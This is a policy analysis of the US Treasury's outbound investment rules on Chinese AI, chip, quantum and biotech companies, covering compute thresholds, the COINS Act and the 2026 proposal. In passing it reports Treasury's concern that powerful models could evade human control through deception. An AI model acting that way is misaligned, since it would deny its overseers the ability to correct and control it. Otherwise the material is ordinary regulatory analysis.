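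The Treasury Department replied that the rule regulates transactions, not information. IEEPA lets the president regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, and buying shares in a Chinese company is such a transaction. The rule also excludes anything that IEEPA protects. The Treasury said that CFIUS would still take up most of the budget, staff and time of the assistant secretary's office, and that nothing in the 2018 law limited the president's emergency powers.

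The Treasury had the better argument on the main point, since a purchase of shares is plainly a transaction in property. But its answer also shows how indirectly the rule pursues its aim, because the Treasury confirmed that giving a Chinese company access to expertise or contacts is not by itself a covered transaction. An American can therefore advise a Chinese chip start-up without breaking this rule if she does not also invest, although export controls may still apply to what she tells it.

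The objection has lost most of its practical importance because Congress has since given the programme express statutory authority, as HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes.

### Estimates and actual reports

For the draft rule's cost estimate, the Treasury doubled the average of 106 deals a year that it found in a commercial database. Commenters said this was still too few, and one put the rule's impact at ten times the Treasury's estimate or more. The Treasury called that figure unsupported, but for the final rule it tripled the database average, to 318 deals a year by about 180 investors.

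The Treasury left its assumptions about hours and labour costs unchanged. The draft's estimate of $2.8 million to $6.1 million a year would therefore rise by half, to roughly $4.2 million to $9.2 million. The higher figure still leaves out much of what worried commenters. One pointed out that firms would keep records of deals outside the rule in case they had to prove their innocence later. The Treasury added nothing for this, since investors already check most deals and keep records. It also considered the cost of abandoned legal deals nominal, because an investor would give one up only if an alternative was nearly as profitable.

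The US Treasury Department's proposal *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) gives the first figures on actual notifications. In about 21 months, the Treasury had received approximately 100, or some 57 a year, from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals.

That is less than a fifth of 318, but the two numbers measure different things. The estimate covered all deals that the rule might affect, including those it prohibits, and was based on a database's broad sector labels and a rough multiplier. The notifications are reports that investors filed, nearly all of them presumably on legal deals. Investors may have abandoned other deals, used an exception or failed to report. The count can also overstate the number of deals, because an investment involving a convertible note may require two reports.

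So the gap does not show that the Treasury overestimated the number of deals or that investors are ignoring the rule. The Treasury said it was also monitoring investments that might have been prohibited or that nobody had reported, but did not say how many. The government has had few reports to learn from, about one a week.

### The COINS Act and the 2026 proposal

Congress put the programme into law on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, part of the annual defence bill. The Act extends the programme beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela while it remained under Nicolás Maduro's regime, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

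Congress mostly accepted the Treasury's work on transactions. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) describes the Act's definition of a covered transaction as essentially identical to the existing one. The Act also keeps most of the exceptions and penalties, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). But Congress overruled the Treasury on advisory opinions and ordered it to set up a procedure for them, which Skadden expects to be narrow. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, while the Treasury had requested less than $10 million and seven new staff.

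According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the Act gave the Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue new regulations, and the 2024 rule stays in force until then. The Treasury published its draft on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. The draft would replace Part 850 with a new Part 851, though Part 850 would still apply to deals made while it was in force.

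The 2026 proposal keeps the division between prohibited and notifiable deals and reuses definitions from the 2024 rule where the Act allows. But it would ban far more, tightening the rules on AI and chips and adding biotechnology, a sector the Act does not expressly name. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US* (2026) reports that the prohibited activities would include using biological systems to make medicines or biofuels, and developing brain-computer interfaces.

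Two of the other changes depart from choices that the Treasury had defended in 2024.

The first concerns foreign companies' American executives. The 2024 rule only requires them to avoid directing prohibited deals. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the 2026 proposal would also require them to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. The Treasury had narrowed the ban to reduce the fear that foreign firms would see American executives as a liability, and the proposal revives that fear.

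The definition of a Chinese company would also become less exact. The 2026 proposal would keep the 2024 rule's 50 per cent ownership test and add companies whose management a Chinese person can direct by any means, and companies that do their main business in China, wherever their headquarters are. Rhodium Group connects this change with Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. The Treasury had struggled to justify its review of the American venture firm Benchmark Capital's investment in Manus.

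The new test should make such moves less effective, but it will be harder for investors to apply. In 2024, one commenter suggested that the test of a company's financial ties use CFIUS's definitions, including its concept of control. The Treasury refused, saying that the concept depended heavily on the facts of each case and that investors judging their own deals needed clear thresholds.

The Treasury's 2026 proposal would also extend the 2024 rule's ban on otherwise notifiable deals with companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List and several other government lists. According to Rhodium Group, it would add the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies. A notifiable deal would be prohibited if the Chinese company, or one of its affiliates or subsidiaries, appeared on any of these lists. Commenters had asked for a list of covered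 foreign persons, which these lists would still not provide, so investors would have to check companies that appear on none of them. But investors could identify more of the banned deals with a name search alone.

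## How the coverage of AI, chips and quantum technology changed

The rule applies to an American investor only if the Chinese company works on something the Treasury has listed. Officials could borrow measurements for chips from export controls, but AI had no settled equivalent. In 2023 the Treasury planned to sort AI companies by what their software was for. In 2024 it added thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, and in 2026 it proposed to drop both tests and ban investment in any Chinese AI developer.

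### Sorting AI by its use

In the advance notice, the Treasury Department defined an AI system as a machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. That definition covers spam filters as well as missile guidance software, so officials planned to limit the rule by end use. They wanted to cover AI that posed serious security risks and exclude companies whose products were only for consumers or other civilian users.

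They had not yet decided to ban any AI investment. If they did, the ban would apply to companies developing software "designed to be exclusively used" for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. Investors would have to report deals with companies whose software was designed exclusively for certain other uses:

- cybersecurity, digital forensics and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses)
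- controlling robots
- secretly listening to live conversations
- tracking people's location without their cooperation
- recognising faces

The Treasury asked whether "primarily" would work better than "exclusively".

The words "exclusively" and "primarily" do not suit a general-purpose model, because the same large language model can summarise contracts for a bank and intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. If most of its customers are businesses, its developer did not design it exclusively, or even primarily, for spying. An American could therefore have invested in and advised China's most capable AI developer without reporting it, but would have had to report an investment in a firm that made face-recognition software for office doors.

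Some commenters thought the definitions could cover civilian AI unnecessarily. Others recommended that the ban also cover "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, and that the Treasury identify them by technical measures. The Treasury summarised these comments in the proposed rule without naming the commenters.

### The options of June 2024

The Treasury Department first rewrote the end-use test. The proposed rule barred Americans from investing in a Chinese company that designed an AI system exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended one for such a use. The second condition covers many systems that the first would miss because they also have other uses. For example, a company that sells its general-purpose model to an army for planning supplies intends a military use, even if the model can do other things.

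Face recognition, location tracking and covert listening no longer made an investment reportable in themselves. They became examples of how a system might be used for surveillance or intelligence, so face recognition for opening an office door no longer counted. An investment still had to be reported if the company intended its AI system for cybersecurity or for controlling robots. The Treasury did not say what it meant by controlling robots, so on a plain reading an American would still have to report an investment in a company that wrote AI software for robot vacuum cleaners.

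Commenters had also asked for definitions that matched other government programmes, so the Treasury replaced its own definition of an AI system with the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety. The new definition was no narrower, because it included any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly using AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the Treasury had written the definition into its regulation.

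The larger change was a test based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Treasury proposed three possible thresholds for the ban (10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 operations) and three for notification (10^23, 10^24 or 10^25). Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, would have a lower threshold of 10^23 or 10^24, and the Treasury asked whether investors should only have to report those deals.

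The Treasury argued that powerful models could help someone design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It said they could also speed up military decisions and intelligence work. The separate biological limit targeted models that could help design biological weapons. Much of this reasoning came from the AI safety order, which required American developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological ones.

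Training compute has some advantages as a test. A developer normally knows the figure, it does not depend on anyone's intentions, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But the Treasury already saw how the measure might fail. It asked about specialised models that need less computing because their data is better, models that users can retrain to remove safety features, and techniques that improve performance in other ways, such as having a model reason step by step.

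### The final thresholds and DeepSeek-V3

In the final rule, the Treasury set the ban at more than 10^25 training operations and notification at more than 10^23. For biological models, it kept the ban and chose the higher option for the threshold, 10^24. The American company EvolutionaryScale reported using about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model it released in 2024, so a similar model from a Chinese developer would be just over the limit.

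An investor can estimate the training compute of a language model with a common formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

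The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, a week before the rule took effect. According to its technical report, the company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the formula needs the smaller number:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The table shows the result under each workable pair of thresholds if an American wanted to buy a private stake in DeepSeek, assuming the company was otherwise covered and neither the end-use tests nor the government lists discussed below applied.

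| Ban above | Notification above | Investment in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10^23 | Prohibited |
| 10^25 | 10^23 (final rule) | Notifiable |
| 10^25 | 10^24 | Notifiable |
| 10^26 | 10^23 or 10^24 | Notifiable |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | Neither |

Under the final rule, an American could invest but would have to report the investment, because DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the computing power that would have triggered the ban.

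Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The threshold would have barred Americans from investing in a Chinese company that had trained the same model. It would have let them fund V3, even though DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other openly available models, including Meta's.

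The measure still has some use despite this case. Among developers that train equally efficiently, more computing usually produces a better model, and officials would at least have learned of the deal under the lower threshold. But a fixed number becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to train good models with less computing, and DeepSeek had shown this before the rule took effect.

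### Whose computing counts

Developers can also build a model from other models. One commenter on the proposed rule asked the Treasury Department to confirm that the thresholds applied to all the computing involved, including any used to train smaller models that a company later combined. The Treasury agreed. A company that merges several trained models must add up the computing used to train each one and to merge them. If it transfers knowledge from one model to another, it must count the computing used to train both.

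The second case matters because developers often train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Suppose a Chinese start-up trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the formula, this takes 8.4 × 10^22 operations, just below the notification threshold. If the start-up trained the model on DeepSeek-V3's answers, the total would be about 3.4 × 10^24, and an American investor would have to report the deal.

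This closes an obvious loophole, but if the teacher model's developer has never published the model's size or training data, neither the start-up nor the investor can calculate the total.

The same commenter asked whether different versions of a system count as one system or several. The Treasury said that companies should assess each version separately, because a later version may differ from the original in its uses or abilities.

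### Companies that use someone else's model

Several commenters on the proposed rule said its definition of AI was too broad. Many technology firms only add another company's AI model to an existing product, and the commenters feared that the rule would treat all of them as AI developers. One wanted an exemption for medical AI. Others asked the Treasury to delete the part of the definition about products that operate partly using AI.

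The Treasury added explanatory notes but kept the definition almost unchanged, reasoning that a product built around a model could help a country's military as much as the model itself. A company that uses someone else's model counts as a developer only if it does something like designing or substantively modifying the model, and removing the model's safeguards would qualify.

Another note excludes a company that customises or fine-tunes someone else's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further for a particular task. For example, a Chinese insurer could adapt a model to answer its staff's questions about holiday pay without becoming a covered foreign person. The exclusion does not apply to military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses, or to digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control.

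These notes removed much of the worry about covering ordinary businesses without exempting whole industries. They are less helpful to a firm that fine-tunes a model and sells the result. The firm has to decide whether its changes are substantive, and if they are, the computing used to train the original model can put the firm over a threshold.

One commenter thought the Treasury would need its own technical staff to keep up with the AI market. The Treasury replied that it had used other agencies' expertise in writing the rule and would keep doing so.

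### Companies already on government lists

In the advance notice, the Treasury had suggested that it could identify risky AI companies by focusing on those already on another government list with a similar security purpose. Investors would have had far less to check, but the rule would have missed any new company that no agency had noticed.

In the proposed rule, the Treasury instead used the lists to tighten the restrictions by adding the ban on otherwise notifiable deals with listed companies, and it kept the ban in the final rule. Huawei, Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease's example of a gap, designs chips and is on the Entity List, so Americans can no longer buy a private stake in it, even if its chips are ordinary.

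The Treasury reasoned that the government had already found the listed companies to be a threat to American interests. That is a fair starting point, but agencies list companies for foreign policy reasons as well as military ones, and a foreign policy listing is weak evidence of what a company would do with an investor's help. The rule does not apply to listed companies that do no covered work.

### Chips and quantum technology

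The chip provisions changed much less than those for AI. From the start, the Treasury planned to ban American investment in Chinese companies that design or make advanced chips or the tools for producing them. It also planned to make investors report investments in Chinese companies that do any other chip design, manufacture or packaging (assembling a chip with its connections and casing). An American who invests in a Chinese company that designs chips for washing machines therefore has to report it.

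For chip designs, the Treasury took its dividing line from export controls on advanced chips. For manufacture, the Treasury Department listed technical limits in the advance notice, including:

- processors and other logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or smaller
- flash memory with at least 128 layers
- working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less

In June 2024 the Treasury dropped the advance notice's requirement that design software and factory equipment be "exclusively" for making chips. Under that wording, a program that could also lay out circuit boards might not have been covered. The Treasury also added equipment for advanced packaging and items made exclusively for extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process that prints the finest patterns on chips.

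The ban also covered supercomputers above a certain speed that fit within 41,600 cubic feet. The Treasury had asked for a way to distinguish supercomputers from large data centres other than by volume, but it kept the size limit. It extended the ban to companies that develop or produce such machines, as well as those that install or sell them.

Quantum technology has no notification tier, so an investment is either prohibited or unrestricted, unless another part of the rule applies. The Treasury worried that quantum computers could break encryption and endanger military communications. The advance notice covered companies that produced a quantum computer or two kinds of cooling equipment. The proposed rule added other critical components. It also added companies still developing a quantum computer, which matters because a start-up may need years of investment before it has anything to sell.

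For quantum sensors, which have civilian uses in medicine and geology, the Treasury again replaced "exclusively" with a test of whether the company designs or intends them for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses. It did less to protect civilian uses of quantum networks. The rule covers any quantum network for secure communications, whoever uses it, so SIFMA's hypothetical bank with a small quantum network would have been a covered foreign person.

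### The 2026 proposal

The 2026 proposal would widen the chip restrictions. Rhodium Group lists high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need in large amounts, among the new prohibited items, along with radiation-hardened chips and optical parts for AI data centres. Investors would also have to report deals with companies that make equipment for older types of chip.

The 2024 rule covered biology only through AI models trained on biological sequences. For the new biotechnology sector, the Treasury proposed bans, mostly without technical limits, that extend to gene-sequencing technology and laboratory automation. Rhodium Group had expected it to begin by requiring reports, since officials had long struggled to say which biotechnology was sensitive. The law firm Wiley notes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) that the draft would also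 cover hypersonic systems, as Congress required.

The training-compute thresholds would disappear. WilmerHale explains that Americans could not invest in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system". Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that "superintelligence" is Trump's favoured term for AI, though the word suggests a machine far cleverer than people. Rhodium Group reads the definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

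Investments in DeepSeek and in the company that writes AI software for robot vacuum cleaners would go from notifiable to prohibited. Investment in the maker of face-recognition software for office doors, which dropped out of the rule in June 2024, would also be prohibited. In all three earlier versions, the Treasury had said it did not want to sweep in purely civilian AI, and the new draft largely drops that aim. Wiley's description of the changes to the covered technologies as "modest" is therefore hard to accept for AI.

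Rhodium Group attributes the change to AI progressing too fast for a single benchmark to separate advanced models from the rest. DeepSeek-V3 supports that view. A flat ban is also much easier to apply, because an investor no longer has to count operations or work out what a company intends. But a weak benchmark does not explain why the Treasury would ban investment in every developer below it. The Treasury could have kept the end-use test for the ban and required reports on all other AI companies, as it does for ordinary chips.

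The ban would also deprive officials of a source of information, because investors would have no more legal AI deals to report. All the notifications that the US Treasury Department had received by October 2026 concerned chips or AI.
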